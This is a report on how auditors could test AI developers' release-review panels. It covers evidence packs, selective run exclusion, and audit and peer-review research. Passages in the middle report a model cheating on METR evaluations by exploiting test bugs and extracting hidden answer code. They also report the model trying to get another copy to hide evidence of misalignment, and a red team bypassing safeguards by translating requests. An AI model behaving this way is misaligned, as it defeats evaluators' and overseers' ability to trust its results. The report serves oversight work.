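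If the auditor tests all six releases and finds no failures, she knows how the panel performed this year, within the limits of her tests, but much less about next year. By the formula used earlier for planted errors, six clean results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39% in future releases. A panel that neglects its review one time in ten would get through six releases without a failure 53% of the time. If the auditor finds one failure in six, the upper bound rises to 58%.

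After three clean years, or 18 releases, the upper bound on the panel's failure rate is 15%. Getting it down to 5% takes 59 clean releases, or nearly ten years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced most of the panel. The panel could collect evidence faster by also reviewing the lighter tests that developers run between releases under METR's example framework. Thirty clean reviews in a year would bring the upper bound down to 10%. But members may take less care over an interim test than over a release, or more care if they are under less time pressure, so the two kinds of review may have different failure rates.

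The formula also assumes that each release is equally likely to go wrong, but failures are probably more common when a competitor has just launched something or the developer has already announced a date. Six reviews from a quiet year are weak evidence of how the panel will perform when rushed. The auditor should therefore identify which of the six releases were under the most pressure and test those reviews most thoroughly.

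The auditor doesn't have to test every release equally hard. Under AS 2201, auditors should pay more attention where risk is higher, and they need not test controls whose failure couldn't plausibly lead to a serious error. For a smaller version of a model that people already use, tracing one or two questions may be enough. For the developer's most capable new model, she should attend the meeting and redo the review.

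The PCAOB staff's advice on updating earlier tests helps an auditor decide how much evidence the March review provides about the June one. That depends on the risk of the control, the results of the earlier tests, how much evidence they provided, how long ago they took place, and whether anything significant has changed. Simply asking whether anything has changed may be enough for a low-risk control that the auditor tested thoroughly and recently, but it is unlikely to be enough for a subjective control or one whose earlier tests found problems. A release panel's review is subjective and covers a different model each time. If the head of security has also changed since March, the earlier tests of the cyber review provide very little evidence about the June one.

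As with rare accounting controls, a good outcome doesn't replace a test of the panel. If an outside laboratory finds that the June model is safe, that finding isn't evidence that the panel reviewed the model.

### How much to write down

Audit documentation tends to grow every year, as it did after the PCAOB's inspections, so the developer should decide what each record is for. The procedures above need surprisingly few records:

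- the pack and the log exactly as the panel received them
- the reviewer's list of matters to investigate, with the date of each entry
- the answer to each one, the evidence for it, and anything the team changed or tested again
- any objection, how the panel resolved it, and the vote

With these records, another expert could redo the review and compare the results. For the reviewer's reasoning and experience, the auditor can interview him.

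An auditor can get some evidence from the review process itself, without anyone having to fill in a form. Fogarty and colleagues found that several companies run their reviews to fixed dates, such as two days before the end of the quarter, which they call "q minus 2". If the invented panel always receives the pack seven days before the vote, an auditor can check the developer's systems for when the evaluation team sent it and when each member opened it. A member who first opened a 60-page pack ten minutes before voting could not have reviewed it properly.

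Fogarty and colleagues also report that business managers document reviews best when they use them to run the business. So the list of matters should be the one the evaluation team works from when it fixes and repeats tests. If the panel keeps a second version for the auditor, people will write it to please her.

A developer's records may also be incomplete because its staff are afraid to write down their doubts. Homewood and colleagues point out that a record showing that a company knew of a possible harm and did nothing could help to establish negligence in court. A panel member who knows this may raise a concern informally and leave it out of the notes. More forms won't solve this problem, but the developer can reduce it by recording what it did about each concern, since the legal danger comes mainly from having no response. The auditor may also hear some of the unwritten concerns if she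 attends the meeting.

### Observing the panel without changing it

Some companies in Fogarty and colleagues' interviews invite their auditors to the meetings where managers discuss an estimate or make the judgement behind it. The auditor sees how closely people engage with the figures, and the company has less to document. The researchers warn that the discussion may become stilted, or that managers may meet beforehand to agree on what to decide in front of the auditor. They advise companies to tell participants to speak candidly, and auditors to watch the participants' body language. The auditor must only observe, because if she starts asking the questions that the panel should ask, she becomes part of the control she is testing.

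Nobody in those interviews measured how much an auditor's presence changes behaviour, but presumably people usually prepare more when they know someone is watching. A careful meeting in front of the auditor is therefore weak evidence that the panel is careful without her, but a careless one is strong evidence that it is careless in general.

Reviewers may take more care when an auditor is watching, but this matters less if the auditor attends all six meetings, because every release then gets the more careful review. Homewood and colleagues make the same point about "review-time behavior", the habit of changing practices temporarily when a review is due. If reviews coincide with releases, the extra care comes when the developer most needs it.

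Agreement before the meeting is harder to assess. Members should study the pack and ask questions before they meet, so early discussion isn't a bad sign in itself, but it becomes one if five people arrive with the same view and there is no trace of how they reached it. The auditor can read the messages they exchanged during the seven days and ask each member privately when they made up their mind. But the members could have settled the matter by phone, and she might never find out.

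The auditor will also learn what the developer has good reason to protect, such as what an unreleased model can do and which safeguards are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers as carefully as new employees, logging every file they open, and keeping sensitive papers in a supervised room. Gomez and colleagues describe a "clean room", a secure workspace where an auditor can read material without an outside network connection, clipboard or screen capture.

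These measures matter less for the panel than for some other audits, because the auditor doesn't need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which a thief would most want. To redo the head of security's review, she needs the same pack and log he had, because she repeats his comparisons and doesn't rerun the tests. The test results are still sensitive, and Homewood and colleagues rate their confidentiality as high. They rate attending meetings as medium, the same as reading board minutes, so a developer that already shares its minutes would have a weak security argument for keeping an auditor out of the meeting.

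### Who could do this work at an AI developer

Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent body assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. These reviews do not assess whether the framework is good enough, which is the subject of a separate review. By 2025, Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

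The paper compares six kinds of possible reviewer and finds gaps in all of them. The Big Four accounting firms score highly on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, have that knowledge but had never conducted a compliance review. The other four kinds are consultants, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors. The paper therefore suggests that a Big Four firm could work with an evaluation organisation. It also advises developers to prefer a reviewer that sells them no other services, including model evaluations. These suggestions can conflict, because the evaluators who know a developer's models best have often already worked with it.

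The researchers sort the information a reviewer could see into four types. The table shows what each type would add to a test of the June release.

| Type of information | Examples | What the reviewer could test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by management | Whether the panel exists and has formal authority |
| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails | Whether the review has a sound design, and who approved the release |
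| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, attendance at meetings | Whether the head of security followed up his questions |
| Technical | Evaluation results, system logs | Whether he missed anything |

The cheapest of the paper's three versions of a review relies on structural information alone. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that this gives limited assurance, and by the PCAOB's standards it would hardly test operating effectiveness. The middle version adds procedural information and interviews with staff. Only the most thorough version includes message threads, meetings and logs like those the auditor used for the June release. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage the first two versions in their first review, so early reviews may well leave out these records, which are the most important evidence.

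How a reviewer grades the evidence can also weaken the test. The paper suggests turning each commitment in a safety framework into specific controls and checking whether the developer has implemented them. One mock control requires a meeting about the safety case after each release, and the reviewer marks it "yes" or "no". This is clearer than grading the original commitment, but a "yes" could mean only that the meeting took place. US inspectors criticised audit teams for checking no more than that. The developer could avoid the problem by writing controls as detailed as the invented panel's rule, so that the reviewer must mark whether someone investigated and resolved each matter.

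Both of the more thorough versions involve a yearly review. At the invented developer, a yearly reviewer would arrive after as many as six releases, too late to attend any of the meetings. She could still redo the reviews if the developer had kept each pack and log unchanged. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by a release, but expect companies to resist them because they could delay it.

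An internal team could more easily be there at the right time. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's governance and controls and reports directly to the board. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to allocate responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks, but lets them decide who does the work. The team could consist of employees, an outside firm, or an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues think the last option gives the most flexibility. Employees could handle the most sensitive material within the company's security, and the specialists could supply missing expertise and some independence.

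Gomez and colleagues say this team would need operational information such as interviews, incident records and walkthroughs, because without it auditors can assess only whether a control is well designed. If the developer withholds evidence even with safeguards like the clean room, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't see. The paper cites as a precedent METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic provided written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist, and METR rated where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. Most of that evidence is Anthropic's own account of its work, which is the weakest kind in the June example, though readers could at least use METR's ratings to judge how far to trust it.

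The team would also have to work at the same time as the panel. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, and the invented panel has only seven days. An internal auditor could instead collect the pack on the first day, finish her own list before the vote, attend the meeting, and report to the board afterwards. If she found an uninvestigated matter like the website score, she would have to tell the panel before it voted. That would make the release safer, but she should still record the reviewer's miss as a control failure.

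The main weakness of internal auditors is that they work for the company. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see internal audits as "marking one's own homework", and that staff who move over from the safety team could audit controls they designed. They recommend a cooling-off period for such staff.

An outside reviewer could use the internal team's work only to a limited extent. Under AS 2201, an auditor should not rely on people with a low degree of objectivity, however competent they are. The PCAOB staff add that auditors should make little or no use of others' work on controls that need significant judgement. They describe an audit team that relied on a company's internal auditors to test revenue controls. The team repeated none of the tests, and nobody had documented what the internal auditors did. An outside reviewer of the June release should at least redo the cyber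 review herself and see whether she finds the website score that the internal auditor found.

The two proposals fit together reasonably well. Internal auditors could follow all six releases as they happen, and once a year outsiders could redo the riskiest reviews and check how the internal team tested the others. Both papers use methods from industries with long auditing experience, and neither reports a trial at an AI developer.

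## How is the information behind a sign-off tested for completeness and accuracy?

Redoing a review can't reveal an error in the evidence pack, because the reviewer and the auditor can catch only errors that show up in the information they have.

Suppose a reviewer notices 95% of the problems in the test runs he is shown, and a problem is equally likely to turn up in any of 40 runs. If his review pack covers all 40, he has a 95% chance of finding it. If it covers only 31, his chance falls to about 74%, and even a perfect reviewer couldn't do better than 78%. The real figure would probably be worse, because people often leave runs out when the results look strange.

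The PCAOB staff's 2013 alert therefore tells auditors that when a reviewer relies on computer reports, they should test both the review and the controls over the reports' accuracy and completeness. The same applies to information that staff prepare by hand. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) explains why both qualities matter. An auditor who uses inaccurate data on the members of a company's pension scheme may miss a misstatement in the pension balance, and one who uses an incomplete list of newly bought equipment may miss errors or fictitious purchases.

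### What inspectors found in the systems behind reports

The 2013 alert describes three ways audit firms failed to test reports, and the same problems could go unnoticed in an AI developer's evidence pack.

Some firms did not test the general IT controls, which apply across a company's computer systems and include rules on who can change a program. If any programmer can alter the software that lists overdue debts, a report that was right in March may be wrong in June. In its 2025 inspection of KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) described a company that tested and approved changes to a system before using them. KPMG did not evaluate how the company's reviewer judged those changes, so inspectors also rejected KPMG's test of an automated control over purchases that used data from the same system. Similarly, if an engineer at an AI developer can edit, without approval, the software that grades a model's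 answers, a score may fall between two releases because of the edit.

Other firms did not test the query that pulled the data out of the system, or its parameters. Suppose a bank's query collects late loans from branches 1 to 40, and the bank then opens branch 41. The reviewer gets a list with no sign that a branch is missing. Some firms had tested the general IT controls, but the company's report came from a customised query that those controls didn't cover. Similarly, an evaluation team might use a query that selects only runs marked "complete", which would drop every run that crashed, including one that crashed after the model had done something dangerous.

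Firms also found weaknesses in IT controls but did no further work on the reports that depended on those controls. A developer's engineers may know, for example, that the evaluation log loses entries whenever a server restarts. An auditor should ask for the list of known faults in the evaluation software and find out which results each could affect.

Inspectors have continued to find these problems. About 17% of the comment forms that PCAOB inspectors sent in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles concerned poor testing of data and reports. In the 2024 inspections, PCAOB staff still found audit teams that had not considered how incomplete information would affect a reviewer's ability to catch errors. In the 2025 inspections, poor testing of data or reports was still among BDO's most common deficiencies, according to Thomson Reuters, and four of KPMG's eight deficient audits involved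 weak testing of the accuracy or completeness of data or reports.

A developer might respond by having a manager check each pack before the panel sees it, but the auditor then has to test that review too. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes a company with this kind of control over the reports it used to test whether its assets had lost value. PwC tested the control but did not evaluate how the reviewer judged the company's adjustments to the figures.

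### A list of contracts that nobody checked

PCAOB's *2024 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2025), which covers PwC's Canadian firm, gives a simple example of a failure to test completeness. A company reviewed its customer contracts to make sure that it recorded revenue correctly. PwC tested this control by choosing contracts from a report the company had prepared of new and modified contracts, but it did not test whether the report listed them all.

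The PCAOB gave no figures, so suppose the company signed or changed 200 contracts and the report listed 180. The auditor picks 25 from the report and finds that someone reviewed each one carefully, but her sample could not have included any of the 20 missing contracts. If she had picked 25 at random from all 200, she would have had about a 94% chance of including at least one missing contract.

The result is worse if the same cause keeps a contract off the report and away from the reviewer. For instance, a salesperson might agree to a discount by email and never enter the change in the system. The reviewer wouldn't see the change and the report wouldn't list it, so every contract the auditor picked from the report would pass, however large the sample.

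She needs a source that doesn't depend on the report, such as the company's invoices. She could pick 25 customers whose prices changed during the year and check that each change appears on the report. Under the PCAOB's standard on evidence, she could instead test the company's controls over the report. The finding means only that PwC had no basis for assuming the report included every contract, not that any contract was missing.

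### Tracing in both directions

The auditor should test a pack's accuracy by tracing its figures back to their sources. To test its completeness, she should start with the sources and look for each item in the pack, because the first test can't reveal items the pack leaves out.

For the invented developer's September release, the evaluation team's log holds 40 runs, but the pack covers 31. According to the pack, the model solved an average of five of the 20 cyber challenges. The auditor finds seven runs of the cyber test in the log, recalculates the average, and also gets five.

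She then traces the runs in the log to the pack and finds nine missing, three of them cyber runs. She asks who left them out and what rule they used. The analyst who drafted the pack says he removed five runs that crashed, one that used an older version of the model by mistake, and three in which he thought the model had cheated.

A written rule, dated before testing began, allows the team to exclude runs that crash. The auditor checks the times in the log and finds that four of the five crashed within a minute, before the model had started work. The fifth ran for three hours before crashing, so it contains results that the panel should have seen. The run on the older version was rightly left out of the pack, but it gives her a reason to check which version the other 39 used.

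No rule covers cheating, and the analyst decided himself, after seeing the scores, which runs to remove for it. The auditor asks whether he looked for cheating in all ten cyber runs or only in the three with the highest scores. If he checked only those three, any scores he removed were almost certainly high ones.

The three runs scored 8, 9 and 10. In each, the model solved some challenges properly and got the answers to the others by exploiting a fault in the test software. Without the exploits, it solved 3, 4 and 5. The average depends on what the team does with them:

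| Treatment of the three runs | Average challenges solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Count the exploited challenges as failures | 4.7 |
| Leave the three runs out | 5.0 |
| Count the exploited challenges as solved | 6.2 |

The panel has to investigate if the number reaches six. Only one of the three treatments gives a number that high, and the analyst chose one of the other two. He may have had a good reason, but the panel should have made that choice, or at least known about it.

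The log may be incomplete too. The auditor can compare it with the records of the computers that ran the tests, preferably records kept by someone outside the evaluation team. She should take the log directly from the system, because a copy exported by the team is only as reliable as the export. If the system numbers runs automatically, a gap in the numbers shows that someone deleted a run.

A test that the team planned but never ran appears in neither the log nor the computer records, so she also needs the test plan. The KPMG inspection report describes a similar case. A bank's internal team checked the risk ratings of a sample of loans each year, under a plan the audit committee had approved. KPMG tested this control but did not evaluate the team's failure to finish reviewing all the lending units in the plan.

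### How the treatment of cheating changed one model's score

In findings published in June, METR (2026) measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

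| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and 270 hours at nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A reviewer would think the model unremarkable if shown only the lowest estimate, but might want to stop the release if shown only the highest. If a panel had to investigate any model with a time horizon of more than 40 hours, the evaluation team's choice of estimate would determine whether the panel investigated this one.

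Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success can overstate that ability, because a real job may have no such loophole. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Losing a few of these matters a great deal, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in the test take a person eight hours or more, according to a January post by METR (2026).

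METR published all three estimates and wrote that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This seems a reasonable response to a failed measurement, but it made the conclusion depend more on information from OpenAI. An auditor would also want to trace those benchmark scores to their sources.

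A developer's pack should report every defensible figure, as METR did, whenever the choice between them could change the decision. The auditor can also check whether the team chose its main method before seeing the results and scored the previous model the same way.

### Other ways a pack can mislead a panel

Dropped runs are only one way a safety pack can be wrong or incomplete. The auditor can test for each kind of error or omission using the developer's records, although some checks need someone who understands the evaluation software.

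| Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|
| The team tested a different version from the one the developer will release | Compare the model's identifier, settings and safeguards in each run with those of the release version |
| The team made only a weak effort to draw out the model's abilities | Compare the number of attempts, time limits, tools and instructions with the test plan and the previous release |
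| The pack leaves out runs | Look for every run in the log, and ask for the rule behind each omission |
| The summary loses a red-team finding | Choose serious findings from the red team's own notes and look for them in the pack |
| A result arrives after the approval | Compare the delivery date of every test the developer ordered with the date of the vote |
| A model wrote the summary and got something wrong | Trace each claim to its source, then look for important facts from the sources in the summary |

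Results from different model versions can easily get mixed up in a pack because testers often use several. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one that it called "railfree", presumably without some of the usual safeguards. Results from the two bear on different questions, so the pack has to label which version each result came from.

Weak effort is harder to detect because every figure in the pack can be accurate. Suppose the team counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any attempt. A challenge that the model solves in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of counting as solved with ten attempts, but only a 49% chance with three. If the team cut the number of attempts between releases, a more capable new model could score lower than the old one. An auditor who knows little about AI can still spot that the number of attempts changed and ask why.

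A red team tries to make the model misbehave or get around its safeguards. Its findings have to be shortened for the panel, and a short version can be true but misleading. Suppose the red team reports that it got past the safeguards in two of 50 attempts, both times by translating the request into another language. The summary might read "the safeguards blocked 96% of attacks", which is accurate, but the panel would not learn that simply translating a request can get past them. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, auditors must also consider whether information is precise and detailed enough for its purpose. As a further check, the developer could ask the red team to read the summary before it goes to the panel.

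Reports from outside testers can also change on the way to the panel. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But it noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. The panel should therefore receive outside reports directly from the testers, and the auditor can compare the tester's copy with the one in the pack.

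Some results will arrive late, because outside testers and long experiments don't always finish on schedule. The panel can still vote if the pack lists the missing tests and explains why they can wait. Somebody needs authority to reopen the decision if a late result is bad. A good late result doesn't show that the panel had enough evidence when it voted. In a case from the 2025 inspections, KPMG made a similar mistake about timing. It tested one control after the company's year had ended and did nothing to check that the control was the same at year end.

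A developer may also use a model to write the pack. The auditor should ask to see the model's instructions because, much like a query, they determine what it takes from the sources. But a model may write a different summary each time from the same instructions, whereas a query gives the same report each time from the same data. Testing the tool once is therefore not enough, and someone has to check each summary.

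The model under review should not write the only summary of its own tests. OpenAI told METR that internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. A human analyst can also leave things out, as the one in September did, but the auditor can interview him and check his explanation against the log.

A pack may also be incomplete because the developer's monitoring missed some incidents. METR was somewhat reassured by the bad behaviour that OpenAI detected and reported, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. So if the next pack reports fewer incidents, the auditor should check whether the developer monitored as much of the model's activity as before.

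## How often does one expert's review catch another's errors?

The example of the 40 test runs made the generous assumption that a reviewer notices 95% of the problems he is shown. When researchers planted errors in papers for a medical journal, its referees found between a quarter and a third of them. Experiments on auditors, who constantly review each other's work, show more about what makes a review better or worse than about how many errors it catches.

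### Review inside an audit firm

An audit firm reviews its own work in layers. Staff auditors, usually in their first few years, do most of the detailed testing and record it in workpapers, the files that hold tests, evidence and conclusions. A senior reviews the staff auditors' workpapers, a manager reviews the senior's, and the partner who signs the opinion reviews the most important judgements. Bamber and Ramsay (2001) write in *Workpaper Reviews* that managers spend more than half their time on review.

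Firms pay for layers of review because they expect a second person to reduce error. Trotman and Yetton (1985), in *The Effect of the Review Process on Auditor Judgments*, found that judgements varied less after a manager's review, although two seniors working together did about as well. So part of the benefit may come from having a second opinion, whatever the second person's rank.

Simple statistics can explain a gain like this. Suppose auditors' estimates of a loan loss have a standard deviation of σ. If two auditors' estimates have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

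σ√((1 + ρ)/2).

If σ is $1 million and the two people's errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates has a standard deviation of about $0.7 million. If the correlation is 0.6, which is plausible for two people who trained at the same firm and read the same file, the standard deviation is about $0.9 million, so the second person adds little.

Averaging also can't remove a bias that both people share. Trotman (1985), in *The Review Process and the Accuracy of Auditor Judgments*, therefore looked at accuracy as well as variation. According to Bonner (1994), he chose a task that people considered complex to see whether groups and reviewers would reduce systematic bias, which earlier research had found to increase with complexity. He found that review made the judgements more accurate.

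### Which errors each rank finds

Researchers often divide workpaper errors into mechanical and conceptual ones. A mechanical error might be a total that doesn't add up, or a list of 24 invoices where the text says 25. A conceptual error might be testing whether customers' debts are genuine when the risk is that the customers can't pay.

In a 1994 experiment, Robert Ramsay found that managers were better than seniors at finding conceptual errors and seniors were better at finding mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, had seniors and staff auditors review a hypothetical set of workpapers and found a similar pattern, with seniors more accurate at finding conceptual errors and staff auditors more accurate at finding mechanical ones. They then combined individual auditors' results into pairs, and a senior paired with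 a staff auditor outperformed two seniors or two staff auditors.

Some invented detection rates show why. Suppose a file contains equal numbers of mechanical and conceptual errors, and the two reviewers work independently.

| Reviewers | Mechanical errors found | Conceptual errors found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One staff auditor | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| One senior | 30% | 70% | 50% |
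| Two staff auditors | 91% | 51% | 71% |
| Two seniors | 51% | 91% | 71% |
| One of each | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The mixed pair does best because each person catches errors the other tends to miss. In a real firm, the senior may see the staff auditor's notes and assume someone has already checked the arithmetic, which would reduce the gain.

If each rank has its strengths, a firm might tell seniors to look only for mechanical errors and managers only for conceptual ones, as the professional literature recommended. *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (Bamber and Ramsay, 1997) tested this advice on 35 managers and 39 seniors from one accounting firm, who reviewed a realistic set of workpapers. Half did specialised reviews and half looked for both kinds of error. Seniors and managers together were more effective than either rank alone, but the specialised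 reviewers were significantly less accurate than the others and took longer on average.

One possible explanation is that the two kinds of error are connected. A total that doesn't add up may lead a reviewer to a test that the auditor never finished, and a manager told to ignore arithmetic won't follow that lead. The invented release panel assigns one member to each risk, so this experiment doesn't directly count against it. But the experiment is a reason not to have the head of legal check the pack's wording while the chief scientist checks its reasoning.

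Reviewers also seem to catch more errors when they have practiced the underlying work. In a dissertation, *The effect of off-site audit work on the judgment quality*, staff auditors who had first prepared basic audit work found more of the planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. Similarly, a release panel member who has never run an evaluation may not recognize a truncated run.

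Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, found that reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about workpaper errors, and that seniors were no better calibrated than staff auditors. An auditor who interviews a panel member should therefore give little weight to the member's confidence that they would have spotted a mistake.

### What a reviewer knows about the preparer

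A reviewer usually knows who prepared the work and has an opinion of them. Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, studied real teams of managers and seniors whose firm had rated each person as outstanding or average. Each manager evaluated memos by one outstanding senior and one average senior, first with the names on the memos and later without them. The average managers rated the outstanding seniors' memos above the average seniors' memos only when they could see the names. The outstanding managers did not show this effect.

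The managers always saw the named memos first, so some of the difference could come from reading them a second time. The main problem, though, is interpreting the difference, since relying on a reputation is often sensible. If a senior's last 20 memos were sound, the next one probably is too, and a busy manager has to decide where to look hardest. But if managers do this, the firm has no independent check on its best people, and their mistakes are the least likely to be found.

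Experienced reviewers may still be influenced by their opinion of the person whose work they review. *Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence on Audit Reviewers’* (2015) studied highly experienced managers and partners and found that their judgements depended on how competent they thought the subordinate was. The perceived competence of the client had no significant overall effect, which is odd because the client produced the figures.

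A release panel can't easily hide analysts' names, because everyone knows who runs the cyber tests. But it can decide in advance which results to trace to the log, so that a trusted analyst's results get the same check as a new colleague's.

### How preparers write for the reviewer

Preparers also adapt to the reviewer. Rich, Solomon and Trotman argued in 1997 that auditors write workpapers partly to persuade. A preparer wants the work accepted without many questions, often knows what the reviewer likes to see, and can write the workpapers to match. *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review* studied this in public sector auditing. Seniors and managers there believed that reviewers differed substantially in what they focused on, and said they adjusted both the presentation and the content of their workpapers to suit.

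A change in content is more worrying than a change in presentation, which is mostly harmless because some people prefer charts. If the head of security always asks about industrial control systems, the evaluation team will probably give him several pages on them and less on attacks against websites. An auditor could look for this by comparing the packs from before and after the reviewer changed.

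The format of the argument matters too. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, asked auditors to assess a company's control environment (the attitudes and oversight surrounding its controls) in a case based on a real client that had experienced fraud. Some auditors wrote a memo supporting their conclusion, some wrote a balanced memo, and some gave the important positive and negative evidence for each component of the task.

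Auditors who used the component approach were more likely than the others to think that the company's controls would prevent fraud, even though that approach sounds the most thorough. Most of the evidence was positive, as it can be even at a company with fraud, and the component format drew the auditors' attention to more of the positive evidence. The memo's format could affect the reviewers' judgements as well as the writers'.

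If an evidence pack goes through 40 test results one by one and 37 are reassuring, the panel will spend most of its time on those 37, although the other three may determine whether the release is safe. The pack could begin with the results that count most against release, followed by the full list.

### Hearing the boss's view first

Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company was likely to stay in business. All learned the same partner's view, some before evaluating the evidence and some afterwards. Those who learned it beforehand rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with that view, and their final judgements also agreed with it more.

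A junior auditor may be right to give a partner's opinion some weight, since it is useful information. But if he reads the evidence in the light of that opinion and then adds the opinion on top, he counts it twice. The firm also loses most of the value of a second reader, because his errors are now more correlated with the partner's, which means a higher ρ in the formula above.

In a second experiment, Wilks tested whether auditors anticipate this effect. They expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not expect hearing a supervisor's view earlier to increase agreement. So a supervisor who shares her opinion on the first day probably doesn't realize that the timing matters.

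If the chief scientist, who chairs the invented panel, writes on the first day that the model looks fine, the other four members may read the whole pack differently. He could hold back his view until each member has sent in a list of concerns and a private probability. An auditor can check the dates on the messages to see whether he did.

### Face-to-face and electronic review

Auditors prepare their work differently depending on the kind of review they expect. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared auditors who expected a face-to-face review, an electronic review or no review. Those who expected a face-to-face review made better judgements, felt more accountable and relied less on the previous year's workpapers, but worked less efficiently. Those who expected an electronic review generally did no better than those who expected none.

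A follow-up study, *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* (Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel, 2007), matched preparers with reviewers. Preparers who expected an electronic review generally wrote poorer documentation. Their reviewers did not recognise this or make up for it, so the reviewers' judgements were worse too. *The effect of alternative types of review on auditors' procedures and performance* (Payne, Ramsay and Bamber, 2010) also found that the type of review auditors expect affects which procedures they concentrate on and how well they perform.

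In these experiments, electronic review meant remote comments on electronic files. A video call with a shared screen probably falls somewhere between that and an in-person meeting, so neither result necessarily applies to it.

For a release panel, the evaluation team should expect to answer questions in person. The analyst who removed three cyber runs in September might have written down a rule or consulted someone if he had known he would have to explain the number of runs to the head of security face to face.

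### Planted errors in medical papers

The experiments on auditors compare one kind of review with another. Medical publishing is a better source for the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Medical journals send papers to outside experts, called referees or peer reviewers, before deciding whether to publish them.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reviewers who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight. According to *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five.

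The researchers also varied whether reviewers had to sign their reports. Reviewers who signed found an average of 1.7 or 1.8 weaknesses, depending on whether they knew who had written the paper, and those who didn't sign found 2.1 or 1.9. The differences were not statistically significant, so there was no evidence that signing made reviewers more careful.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They took three published papers describing randomised trials, disguised them, and added nine major and five minor errors. They got 609 reviewers to agree to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a self-taught package, and a third received no training. Reviewers received the second paper two or three months later and the third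 about six months after that.

Before the training, according to a later analysis of the same trial by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The training helped a little:

| Group | Major errors found in the second paper | Major errors found in the third paper |
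|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

By the third paper, the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the first review and for multiple comparisons. Yet 81% of those who answered a question about the workshop had expected their reviews to improve.

Reviewers also differed greatly. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 in the number of errors each reviewer found in the first paper. If every reviewer had had the same chance of finding each error, and finding one had not affected the chance of finding another, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. So some reviewers were probably consistently better or tried harder, and an average detection rate is a poor guide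 to any one expert's.

### More reviewers and harder errors

If one referee finds 29% of errors, a journal could use more referees, but how much that helps depends on whether the errors are equally hard to find. The table compares two cases in which each referee finds 29% of errors on average. In the first, all errors are equally hard to find. In the second, each referee has a 50% chance of finding any error in the easier half and an 8% chance of finding any error in the harder half.

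| Independent referees | Found if all errors are equally hard | Found if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 55% |
| 5 | 82% | 65% |
| 9 | 95% | 76% |

The second case is closer to what Schroter and colleagues found. Biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments, was the error reviewers caught most often in all three papers, and more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it. Reviewers were more likely to miss errors about the context of the study, so extra reviewers mostly find the same easy errors again.

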